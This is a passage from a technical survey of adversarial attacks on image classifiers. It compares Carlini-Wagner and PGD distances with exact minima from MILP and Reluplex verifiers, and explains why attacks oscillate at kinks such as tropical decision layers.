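The proof starts inside the ball, where the gradient never vanishes, so the loss keeps rising until the walk reaches the surface. There, the walk can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that none of these points is a saddle and that the walk stays away from local minima of the loss, so the walk must approach a local maximum.

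If the ball is smaller still, the gradient points in nearly the same direction everywhere inside it. The loss surface then has only one local maximum, so PGD finds the highest loss in the ball. This is essentially the case of a linear model with one output.

The assumptions are far from the conditions of a normal attack:

- The weights are random, as they are before training.
- The number of hidden units is at least of order d^(5/2), which for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is about 17 million, up to a constant factor.
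- The ball's radius is at most of order 1/(ln m)², and the steps are small as well.
- The output stays a fixed distance away from the label throughout the ball.

The first assumption limits the result most, because there is little reason to attack an untrained network. Training also tends to violate the last assumption by bringing the output closer to the label. Deng and colleagues present the theorem as a result about the beginning of adversarial training. In their experiments with a deeper network on MNIST, PGD easily escaped low-loss points after ten epochs of adversarial training, but escaped them with much more difficulty after a hundred.

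Even where the theorem applies, a local maximum may not be an adversarial example. The trap in the three-class example was such a maximum, although that trap cannot occur in the theorem's network, which has only one output and so no competing wrong classes.

### The Warsaw study

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, took the opposite approach and looked for disagreement between runs. Working at the Warsaw University of Technology, they wanted to show that adversarial attacks are a good benchmark for global optimisation, the search for the best of many local optima. Their objective rewards a high loss and penalises a large change:

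−ln p_y(x + δ) − α‖δ‖₂²,

where p_y is the probability of the true class. They attacked ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a local search that uses no gradients.

The search starts at the image and repeatedly picks one of its pixel values at random, raises it by a fixed step, and keeps the change if the objective doesn't fall. Once the model misclassifies the image, the search lowers each changed value in turn as far as it can without losing the misclassification. The paper's text gives 1,000 runs per image, although the captions also mention 100. The runs changed different pixels and often ended with different objective values. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima.

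A linear model shows that this does not follow. Suppose an input has 100 pixel values and the margin is

m = 0.95 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀₀).

The boundary is a single plane, and its nearest point in the L2 norm is the one where every value rises by 0.0095, at a distance of 0.095. With a step of 0.1, the Warsaw search crosses the boundary after ten increases. If these affect ten different pixel values, the second phase lowers the first of them to about 0.05 and can't lower the rest. The search ends at a distance of

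√(9 · 0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.30,

more than three times the minimum. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten values out of 100, so two runs will almost never end at the same point. If a run happens to raise the same value twice, it usually ends farther away still.

None of these end points is a local minimum of distance for an attack that can change several pixels together. Lowering one changed value by 0.01 and raising an untouched one by 0.01 keeps the margin the same and shortens the total change. C&W makes such adjustments at every step, but the Warsaw search never does. From any of its end points on this linear model, a well-tuned C&W run would move to the same nearest boundary point.

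The search has two other restrictions that could produce the same effect. It never makes a pixel darker than the original, so it cannot use pixels that would need darkening. In a linear model where those pixels account for half the sum of squared weights, the closest adversarial example it could find would be √2 times as far away as the true closest one. Its first phase also stops as soon as the class changes, even if the objective is still rising, so the final values depend on where each run crossed the boundary.

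Zarzecki and Arabas may still be right about their networks, since the dips that Mądry and colleagues measured between end points also suggest several local maxima. To test the claim for gradient attacks, one could start C&W from each end point of Zarzecki and Arabas's search, using the same well-chosen penalty constant. If the runs converged to one adversarial example, the search would have caused the spread. Different final distances would be much stronger evidence for several local minima.

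They also compared several evolutionary algorithms and other global search methods on the same task, running each 100 times per image. With each CIFAR-10 pixel value allowed to change by at most 0.01, nearly all runs failed. Differential evolution succeeded in 2.6% of cases when the objective had no distance penalty. Yet on the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, gradient methods needed changes of less than 0.01 on average. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the runs consistently failed because searching 3,072 dimensions without gradients is difficult, rather than because adversarial examples were lacking.

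## Carlini-Wagner and PGD checked against the exact nearest boundary point

For neural networks, every distance so far has been an upper bound found by an attack. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. On a small enough network, researchers can use one to find the true minimum distance and compare it with the distance that C&W or PGD found.

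### How a verifier finds the minimum

A ReLU network would be linear if its units could not switch on and off, and a verifier can express the switching with linear constraints. Suppose a unit's input v is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe its output z = max(0, v) with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

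z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ v − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal v. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly. The rest of the system consists of the linear equations between layers, a limit of δ on the change to each pixel, and the condition that a chosen wrong class has the largest logit. Any solution is an adversarial example within δ, and if there is no solution, no such example exists.

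Once every a has a fixed value, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. If this looser problem has no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the solver picks one a, treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases, and discards a case as soon as its looser version has no solution.

An adversarial example within δ is also within any larger distance, so binary search can narrow down the minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, start with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit equal to the distance that C&W found. They then use a verifier, Reluplex, to test a distance between the two. If Reluplex finds an example within that distance, the upper limit drops, and if it proves there is none, the lower limit rises. They stop when the limits are less than 0.001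 apart, which takes at most six tests if the upper limit starts at 0.042. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs.

### Why exact answers take so long

The number of on-off patterns doubles with every unit. A network with 72 hidden units has up to 2⁷², or about 5 billion trillion. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed example quickly by running the network on it. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If p and q are 0 or 1, then

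ReLU(p + q − 1) equals 1 only when both p and q are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1.

One can therefore build a classifier that changes its prediction exactly when the input satisfies a given logical formula. A fast exact attack on all ReLU classifiers would also quickly decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, which no known algorithm does in polynomial time. Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that verifiers therefore either approximate or use more computation.

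This result covers the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. If a unit's input cannot change sign within the ball, the unit needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 units. In one, 121 units could switch on average, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In the other, 546 could switch on average, and verification took 136 seconds per image. In their largest network, with 107,496 units, only about 1,900 could switch, and their verifier reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of the test images.

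Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 64.5% of cases on two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and 87.5% on a network of similar size for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It also settled all 18 cases on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, though some of those cases allowed only a single pixel to change.

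Each of these cases concerns one fixed radius. Finding a minimum distance requires testing several radii, and those close to the minimum are usually the hardest to test. The exact distances below come from networks with at most about 80,000 weights.

### Ten digits with nine targets each

Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 24 units each, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%. They trained a second copy to resist PGD attacks. They then attacked ten test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which gave 90 runs for each network and norm. Each run started with C&W, and Reluplex then searched for a closer adversarial example.

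| Network and norm | Runs included | C&W, mean distance | Reluplex, mean distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 that finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L∞ | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 that finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, L1 | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 that finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
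| Adversarially trained, L∞ | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 that finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Encoding it adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which slows Reluplex down. Only six L1 runs finished on the ordinary network, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion from the 34.9% figure.

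Under L∞ the gap is about 12% on both networks. C&W therefore measured the benefit of adversarial training almost correctly, even though it overstated the distances. In the 35 L∞ runs that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised C&W's mean distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The exact mean rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. But in seven of those runs, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

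The last column averages the percentage improvement of each run, so it can differ from the percentage change in the mean distance. For the 64 L1 runs that finished on the adversarially trained network, the mean distance fell by only 1.2%, but the average improvement was 6.3%. The percentage improvement must therefore have been larger, on the whole, in runs where the adversarial example was closer to the input.

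Some individual gaps were much larger than 12%. Carlini and colleagues write that in many instances the exact example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best, so the attack's distance was 43% to 67% too large. When C&W did badly for one target class, it often did badly for the same image's other targets. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact L∞ examples were 21% to 47% closer than C&W's. If all nine of those runs finished and their average was near the middle of that range, the gap in the other 72 runs averaged about 9%.

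### A walk that starts in the wrong direction

Carlini and colleagues examined the most extreme cases and found that, for most targets, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example and then settled in a worse local minimum. When they moved the starting point a small step from the image towards the exact nearest example, descent converged to that example. Random steps before the descent did not help significantly.

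This is strong evidence of separate basins of attraction. C&W could reach the nearest example and stay there, so neither the penalty nor the step size prevented it from finding the minimum. When it missed that example, it had started outside the right basin. A similar experiment would settle why 400 C&W runs missed a closer example in the BOSH study.

Random steps failed, as one would expect in 784 dimensions. In the L∞ version of the three-class example, a random start almost never moved far enough towards the nearer boundary, whereas under cross-entropy a step of 0.08 in the right direction in every pixel would succeed every time.

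The three-class example does not fully explain these failures, because there the walk went towards the wrong class, whereas here each run had a fixed target. If the logits were linear, the penalty in C&W's objective for a fixed target would be the largest of several linear functions, and therefore convex. The distance is also convex, so the whole objective would be convex and every local minimum would be global. The failures at local minima must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity. Either the target class's region has several locally nearest points, or the logits' gradients change along the way and divert the walk. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

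Stepping towards the nearest example also doesn't give an attacker a remedy, since the attacker would already have to know that example. Carlini and colleagues do not report how large the steps were or how many cases they tried. Their diagnosis fits the large gaps best. Part of the typical 12% gap may come from imprecise optimisation, because the L∞ version of C&W had already performed worse than iterative FGSM in Carlini and Wagner's comparison on CIFAR-10.

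### The runs that did not finish

On the ordinary network, Reluplex timed out on 52 of the 90 L∞ runs. For these, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest distance found by then, which could be the C&W distance that Reluplex had started from. This is why the gap falls from 11.6% to 6.0% when all 90 runs are included, and why 6.0% is a lower limit on the true average gap.

One can work out how the unfinished runs differed by subtracting the finished runs from the totals. C&W's mean distance was about

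(90 · 0.063 − 38 · 0.042) / 52 ≈ 0.078

in the unfinished runs, nearly twice the 0.042 of the finished ones. Reluplex had improved on C&W in the unfinished runs by about 2% on average when time ran out. The 38 finished runs are therefore not a random sample, because they favour images and targets with close adversarial examples. The gap for the others could be smaller or larger than 12%.

The adversarially trained network is better evidence because 81 of its 90 L∞ runs finished. Even if C&W had found the nearest adversarial example in the other nine, the average gap would still be about 10.5%. This network was easier to verify even though its adversarial examples were farther away, which surprised Carlini and colleagues. They checked whether fewer of its units changed state between the image and the adversarial example, but found no significant difference.

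### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues mainly measured error rates at a fixed radius rather than minimum distances. For each test image, they used their verifier to search for an adversarial example within ε in the L∞ norm. They did the same with PGD and compared the two error rates, which include images the network misclassifies without any attack. A range in the exact column means the verifier ran out of time on some images.

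| Network | ε | No attack | PGD | Exact | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, 48,064 units, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | at least 7% |
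| MNIST, 48,064 units, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | at least 34% |
| MNIST, 500 units, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | at least 28% |
| MNIST, 400 units, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | at least 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,244 units, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | at least 15% |
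| CIFAR-10, 107,496 units, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | at least 18% |

Each row is a separate network. "Certified" networks were trained to minimise a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. Among the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example within ε, the last column gives the share for which PGD failed to find one, calculated as (exact − PGD) / (exact − no attack).

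On every network, the verifier found adversarial examples for all the images on which PGD succeeded and for some that PGD missed. In the 4,804-unit certified networks, the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed rose from 11% at ε = 0.1 to 43% at ε = 0.4. A different network was trained for each ε, so the increase comes from both the larger ball and the difference in training.

PGD does not clearly do better or worse as networks grow. It missed at least 18% of the vulnerable images on the largest network, about the same share as on some of the small ones. But the largest network had certified training, which is unusual because it leaves few units able to switch. That is why a verifier can handle a network this large.

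### The examples just inside the limit

In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues examined which adversarial examples PGD misses. A PGD run finds an adversarial example only if it starts in the basin of attraction of one. For a single image, the success rate over random starts is therefore the share of the ball that these basins fill. Measuring this rate for each image would take many runs, so they ran PGD once per image and grouped the images by their exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, in steps of 0.01. The success rate in each group estimates the average share of the ball that the basins fill for those images.

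PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues had expected a decline, because when an adversarial example is very close to the image, the ε-ball probably contains more adversarial points, with larger basins around them.

PGD also has little room for error when the boundary is near the edge of the L∞ ball. Suppose the logits are linear, all 784 pixels have equal weight, and every pixel has moved by the full ε. The attack can then succeed with up to 196 pixels moved in the wrong direction if the boundary is at 0.5ε, but with only 19 if it is at 0.95ε. On a network, the signs of the gradient change along the way, so PGD can easily end with 20 pixels moved in the wrong direction. The decline near ε may therefore come partly from runs that move most pixels correctly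 but stop just short of the boundary.

They also found that when the minimum distance was well below ε, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for a larger ε than on those trained for a smaller one, even at the same minimum distance. Falling short doesn't easily explain this, because a larger ball leaves more room for error at that distance and should make PGD succeed more often. The basins must have been smaller in the networks trained for larger ε.

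A single run per image cannot show how basin size varies within a group. A success rate of 60% could mean that every image has a 60% chance, so five restarts would find about 99% of the examples. It could also mean that 60% of the images always succeed and the rest never do, so restarts would not help. On logit-pairing networks, the chance of success varied greatly between images.

If most of the missed examples are close to ε, a high miss rate need not mean a large error in distance, since PGD would find them with a slightly larger radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many images as possible have their nearest adversarial example just inside ε. The network would look robust to PGD at that radius but would still be vulnerable.

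### Seven attacks on eighteen networks

Marro and Lombardi repeated the exact-distance test on a much larger scale. They trained three small network designs for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, each in three ways, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 weights per network. They ran seven attacks on about 2,250 test images from each dataset, then computed the exact L∞ distance for each image with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The attacks could end in any wrong class, unlike the targeted runs on the ten digits. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

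These are the average amounts by which each attack's distance exceeded the exact minimum, at the stronger of two settings:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| C&W | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Closest result from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves to the approximation's nearest boundary. Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest radius at which FGSM and PGD each succeeded. PGD's average error of 11% on MNIST is modest compared with the shares of vulnerable images it missed at a fixed radius ε, which fits the idea that the nearest adversarial examples for many of those images were just within ε. All these errors are much smaller than Sign-OPT's on ordinary boosted trees.

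No single gradient attack was best on both datasets. Combining attacks helped because they did badly on different images. On MNIST, PGD alone overestimated the distance to the nearest boundary point by 11.0%. Adding C&W reduced the error to 8.0%, and also adding the Brendel & Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary, reduced it to 4.7%. Leaving FGSM out of the full pool of attacks made no difference.

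Part of each attack's error comes from its settings. On CIFAR-10, the Brendel & Bethge attack overestimated the distance by 509% with the "strong" settings and by 51% with the "balanced" ones. The strong settings allowed 25 times as many steps but started with steps a hundred times smaller, so many of the attack's walks along the boundary had probably not finished. Both settings were tested on the same networks, so the boundary's shape cannot explain the difference.

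For all six designs, the pool's error was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The largest increase was from 4.5% to 8.8%. Carlini and colleagues had found no such increase for C&W alone, whose error was 12.3% on the ordinary network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one, but they had only 35 runs. If the larger study is right, attacks make adversarial training look slightly more effective than it is.

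Marro and Lombardi also left out cases that the verifier did not solve to optimality, which were 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. This doesn't seem to have biased the results much. On the smallest CIFAR-10 design, the verifier solved every case, and the pool's error was between 2.1% and 3.1%, close to the overall average.

They argue that a predictable overestimate does little harm because one can correct for it. For example, if an attack's distances were always 10% too high, dividing them by 1.1 would make them exact. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact ones. For C&W alone, it explained 91% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. But fitting the line requires exact distances for the network in question, and there is no reason to think a correction from small, normally behaving networks would work on one with gradient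 masking, where FGSM or PGD can miss almost every adversarial example.

### Larger networks

The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because it only concerns whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius. The 2025 competition reused cases from 2023 that the developers of α,β-CROWN had prepared on two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with about 70,000 weights each. Transformers are harder to verify than the fully connected and convolutional networks above. The developers removed every image on which PGD found an adversarial example within 1/255, using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple verifier could prove safe. They kept 200 cases. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of these safe and found no adversarial example in the other 75, which remained open.

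If PGD with 1,000 restarts often missed adversarial examples at this radius, some of the missed examples would probably have been found. But they may be among the 75 unresolved cases, and 1/255 is a very small radius. The result is weak evidence of how PGD performs with a single start or in a larger ball.

The same developers also built SoundnessBench, a set of 50 cases on a network with 1.7 million weights. Each case has a planted counterexample designed to be hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT, another verifier, found 30 and reported 12 other cases as safe. A third, CORA, found none and reported 18 cases as safe. Both verifiers' reports of safety must be wrong, because every case has a counterexample. A verifier's answer is therefore reliable only if its code is correct. Rounding can also affect the result, and Kaulen and colleagues saw some counterexamples work on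 one machine and fail on another.

*E-Globe* (2026) compares how closely PGD and a newer verification method approach the worst output within a fixed ball, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. It does not compare distances to the boundary. PGD took about 0.002 seconds on average, but its results often differed from the optimum by more than 0.2, while the new method stayed within 0.005. PGD can therefore find an adversarial example whose output is still far from the worst in the ball. In that case the gap does not affect robust accuracy, which depends only on whether the prediction changes.

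When the exact minimum distance is too hard to compute, an approximate verifier can still give a lower bound on it. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best such bound under L∞ was less than half the true minimum. An attack that overestimates the minimum by 10% or 20% is much more accurate, but only the lower bound comes with a proof that no adversarial example is closer than the distance it gives.

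## Kinked boundaries that make the Carlini-Wagner attack oscillate

In the verifier experiments, the worst C&W results came from walks that had settled in the wrong basin. A walk can also fail in the right basin if the function it descends has a sharp kink, because it can jump back and forth across the kink while hardly advancing along it. Not every kink traps a walk, and the one in the worked example's wedge was harmless. Whether a kink traps the walk depends on how far the gradient turns there and how the attack chooses its step size.

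### Bouncing across a kink

The kinks that cause the oscillation come from max operations. The gradient of max(a, b) is the gradient of whichever term is larger, so it contains no information about the other. A downhill step lowers the larger term but may raise the other enough to make it the larger one. The next step then lowers that term and may raise the first again.

Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, illustrate this with the function

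F(x) = max(x₁² + 2x₂, x₁² − 2x₂),

which has its minimum, 0, at the origin. (The gradient they print has −2.2 in one place where this function gives −2.) The gradient is (2x₁, 2) where x₂ is positive and (2x₁, −2) where it is negative. With a fixed step size of 0.1, a walk from (1, 0.3) goes as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | F | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.60 | (2, 2) |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.84 | (1.6, 2) |
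| 2 | 0.64 | −0.1 | 0.61 | (1.28, −2) |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.46 | (1.02, 2) |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.1 | 0.21 | (0.21, −2) |

The walk still progresses in x₁, but x₂ alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, so F never falls below 0.2. An attack that needed F below 0.1 would fail however long it ran, but would succeed with a step size of 0.02.

If the gradients on the two sides have equal length and an angle θ between them, a zigzagging walk advances by cos(θ/2) times the distance it travels. That fraction is 54% at step 2 in the table and 11% at step 10. A steeper kink also requires smaller steps. To keep x₂ within 0.01 of the kink, the step size here can be 0.01, and x₁ then takes 114 steps to shrink to a tenth of its value. If 100|x₂| replaces 2|x₂| in F, the step size has to be 0.0002, and the same progress takes about 5,800 steps.

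Shrinking the steps too quickly can stop the walk altogether. Asl and Overton (2017), in *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search*, studied the function

f(x) = a|x₁| + x₂ + … + xₙ,

which has no minimum, since it falls without limit as x₂ does. Their walk sets each step length with a line search, a standard procedure that accepts a step only if it lowers f by a set share of what the slope predicts. They prove that for large enough a, the walk converges to a point on the kink from any start with x₁ ≠ 0.

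The two-coordinate case with a = 5 and a required share of a tenth shows why. A step that lands too far beyond the kink doesn't lower f enough, so the search accepts only lengths proportional to |x₁|. Each step reduces |x₁| to at most 88% of its previous value, so the step lengths shrink geometrically, and a walk that starts with x₁ = 1 lowers x₂ by at most about 3.1 in total. With a fixed step size, the walk would bounce across the kink but keep lowering x₂ forever.

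### The same problem in C&W's L∞ attack

Carlini and Wagner encountered this oscillation when they first adapted their attack to the L∞ norm by substituting it for the squared L2 distance. The L∞ norm is itself a maximum, so its gradient reduces only the largest pixel change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm penalizes the first change but not an increase in the second. After one step the second may be larger, and the two keep changing places. Carlini and Wagner found that the search quickly got stuck alternating between two poor solutions.

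This is even slower with more pixels. If all 784 pixels of a digit have changed by 0.2 and each step reduces one pixel's change by 0.01, lowering the norm to 0.19 takes 784 steps, even if the margin penalty doesn't increase any of the changes in the meantime.

Their remedy replaces the norm with a penalty on every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ:

Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. When all the changes are below τ, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from its current point. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. The new penalty also has kinks, one wherever a pixel's change equals τ. But its gradient reduces every change above τ at once, so the attack can't alternate between reducing one and reducing another.

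The factor of 0.9 makes the result somewhat coarse. The attack does not reduce the changes further once they are below τ, and the last threshold that works can be up to 11% above the smallest possible one. This may explain part of the 12% average gap that Carlini and colleagues later measured between C&W and the exact L∞ minimum, if their runs used the same factor.

### A last layer made of maxima and minima

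Some networks put maxima into the classifier itself. Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024), in *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the last layer of an image classifier with one that measures tropical distance. The name comes from tropical geometry, which builds its algebra on maxima and sums. The layer stores a reference vector w for each class and compares it with the vector u of features that the previous layer computes:

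d(u, w) = maxᵢ(uᵢ − wᵢ) − minᵢ(uᵢ − wᵢ).

The distance is the largest coordinate difference minus the smallest. If the differences are 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.5, the distance is 1.3. The network predicts the class whose reference vector is closest, so the margin is the distance to the nearest wrong class's reference vector minus the distance to the true class's.

Only two of the four differences in this example affect the distance. Its gradient is (1, 0, −1, 0), and a small change to the second or fourth feature has no effect. The margin contains two such distances, so its gradient has at most four nonzero entries, however many features there are. A linear last layer normally passes a gradient to all of them. (The gradient over the pixels need not be sparse in either case, because each feature depends on many pixels.)

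The boundary between two classes has many flat pieces. Each piece corresponds to a choice of which features supply the maximum and minimum in the two distances. With ten features there are 90 · 90 = 8,100 such choices, but most are impossible. Grindstaff and colleagues prove that for two reference vectors in general position with n coordinates, the number of pieces is at most

4·C(n, 4) + 2·C(n, 3) + 2·C(n − 1, 2) + 1,

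where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The bound is 5 for three features, 19 for four and 1,153 for ten. In 1,000 random trials with ten features, the boundary had exactly 1,153 pieces 3.8% of the time. A linear layer has a single flat piece between two classes.

These counts measure how complicated the boundary is in feature space, and the layers before the last one fold it further in pixel space. An attack slows down because the margin's gradient changes abruptly whenever a different feature becomes the largest or smallest. A large number of pieces doesn't slow it by itself.

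To lower this margin, an attack has to reduce the distance to the rival and increase the distance to the true class. Reducing the distance to the rival means lowering a maximum and raising a minimum, which produces oscillation. Increasing the other distance means raising a maximum, which causes no oscillation because the largest feature stays the largest. The walk keeps pushing whichever feature was ahead at the start, much as the walk in the three-class example kept heading for the class that was initially the runner-up.

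The gradient can also vanish. Let the true class's reference vector be (0, 0, 0), the rival's (1, 0.5, 0), and the features (0.2, −5, 3). The distances are 8 and 8.5. In both, the third feature gives the maximum and the second gives the minimum, so any small change to the features alters both distances equally. The margin therefore stays at 0.5 and its gradient is zero, although the boundary is only 2.33 away, at (1.85, −5, 1.35). C&W would not move from this point, whatever the value of c. Pasque and colleagues show such regions in a small example and suggest that they are one reason C&W does badly.

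### Why a failed C&W run says little about robustness

Pasque and colleagues tested their layer on MNIST. C&W raised an ordinary ReLU network's error rate to 99.25%, but raised the tropical network's to only 5.97%. They concluded that the tropical network is especially robust against C&W.

Another result contradicts this. The same tropical network had an error rate of 27.59% under PGD with an L2 limit of 2.8. C&W had no distance limit, as shown by its successful examples on some of the other networks, which averaged well over 2.8. For at least a fifth of the test images, C&W therefore missed adversarial examples that PGD found within its limit. After adversarial training, which should make a network harder to attack, the tropical network's error rate under C&W rose to 22.38%.

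The layer's results were less favourable on the other datasets. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, L2 PGD produced more errors on the tropical network than on the ReLU one (75.17% against 66.85%), but on CIFAR-10 it produced fewer (73.39% against 88.60%). On both datasets, C&W's error rate on the tropical network was lower than PGD's.

An attack with no distance limit should always succeed, because it could change the image into a different digit that the network classifies correctly. So when C&W fails, it has failed to find a solution that exists. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as one of the signs of gradient masking.

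Grindstaff and colleagues, who include one member of the original team, set out to repair the attack. They used two base networks for MNIST, LeNet5 and a modified version of it, and added either a linear or a tropical last layer to each. Both base networks end in ten features, and all four classifiers had a test accuracy above 99%. Following Carlini and Wagner's L∞ remedy, they replaced the tropical distance in the attack with

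Σᵢ max(uᵢ − wᵢ − τ, 0) − Σᵢ min(uᵢ − wᵢ + τ, 0).

This penalises every difference larger than τ in either direction. τ starts at the seventh-largest of the ten absolute differences from the true class's reference vector, so six of them initially exceed it. The attack was also run from ten random starting points near the image. The table gives the success rate, with the mean L2 distance of the successful examples in brackets.

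| Attack | Modified LeNet5, linear | Modified LeNet5, tropical | LeNet5, linear | LeNet5, tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain C&W | 97% (1.63) | 42% (1.82) | 97% (2.08) | 61% (2.51) |
| Smoothed gradient | – | 63% (1.99) | – | 72% (2.28) |
| Ten starts | 100% (1.25) | 59% (2.05) | 100% (0.94) | 73% (1.06) |
| Both | – | 87% (1.59) | – | 98% (1.26) |

The repairs more than doubled the attack's success rate on the modified LeNet5 and removed nearly all its failures on LeNet5. Since the networks themselves had not changed, much of their apparent robustness came from flaws in the attack.

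The two repairs work better together than their separate effects suggest. On LeNet5, each one alone removes roughly 30% of the failures. If their effects were independent, the combined attack would still fail on about 19% of images, but it fails on only 2%. For many images, the attack probably needs both a better starting point and a way to avoid oscillating.

The tropical layer may still provide some real benefit. With both repairs, the mean distance on LeNet5 with the tropical layer was 1.26, compared with 0.94 for the linear layer with ten starts. But both are upper bounds, and the attack may still be weaker on the tropical network. The means also cover different images. A better attack can raise the mean by succeeding on harder images, as happened on the modified LeNet5 when smoothing increased it from 1.82 to 1.99.

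The baseline attack was weak even without a tropical layer. It failed on 3% of images for the linear networks, and using ten starts cut the mean distance on LeNet5 by more than half. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, C&W never failed on an MNIST network, and Xiao, Jiang and colleagues gained only 5% from a pool of 50 starts. One likely reason for the weakness is the stopping rule. Grindstaff and colleagues checked every ten steps whether the objective had fallen and changed the constant c if it had not, while Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000 steps for each c. An attack that bounces across a kink can fail this check while still making progress. The experiment shows that the tropical layer makes C&W much less reliable, but a longer run might remove some of the gap between 42% and 97%.

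The modified distance doesn't fully fix the problem either, because it can differ from the real one. In the three-feature example with τ = 0.5, it gives the stuck walk a useful gradient that increases the first feature. But when that feature reaches 1, the modified margin is zero and the penalty switches off, even though the true class still leads by 0.5.

### Kinks in ordinary ReLU networks

A ReLU network has far more kinks than ten tropical features can produce, but most of them change the gradient only slightly. When one unit switches, the gradient loses or gains only that unit's contribution. Suppose the gradient is the sum of 1,000 contributions of equal length in unrelated directions. Losing one of them turns the gradient by about 2°, and a path that zigzags across such a kink is less than 0.02% longer than a straight one. In a tropical layer, by contrast, switching to a different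 largest feature replaces a whole term of the gradient.

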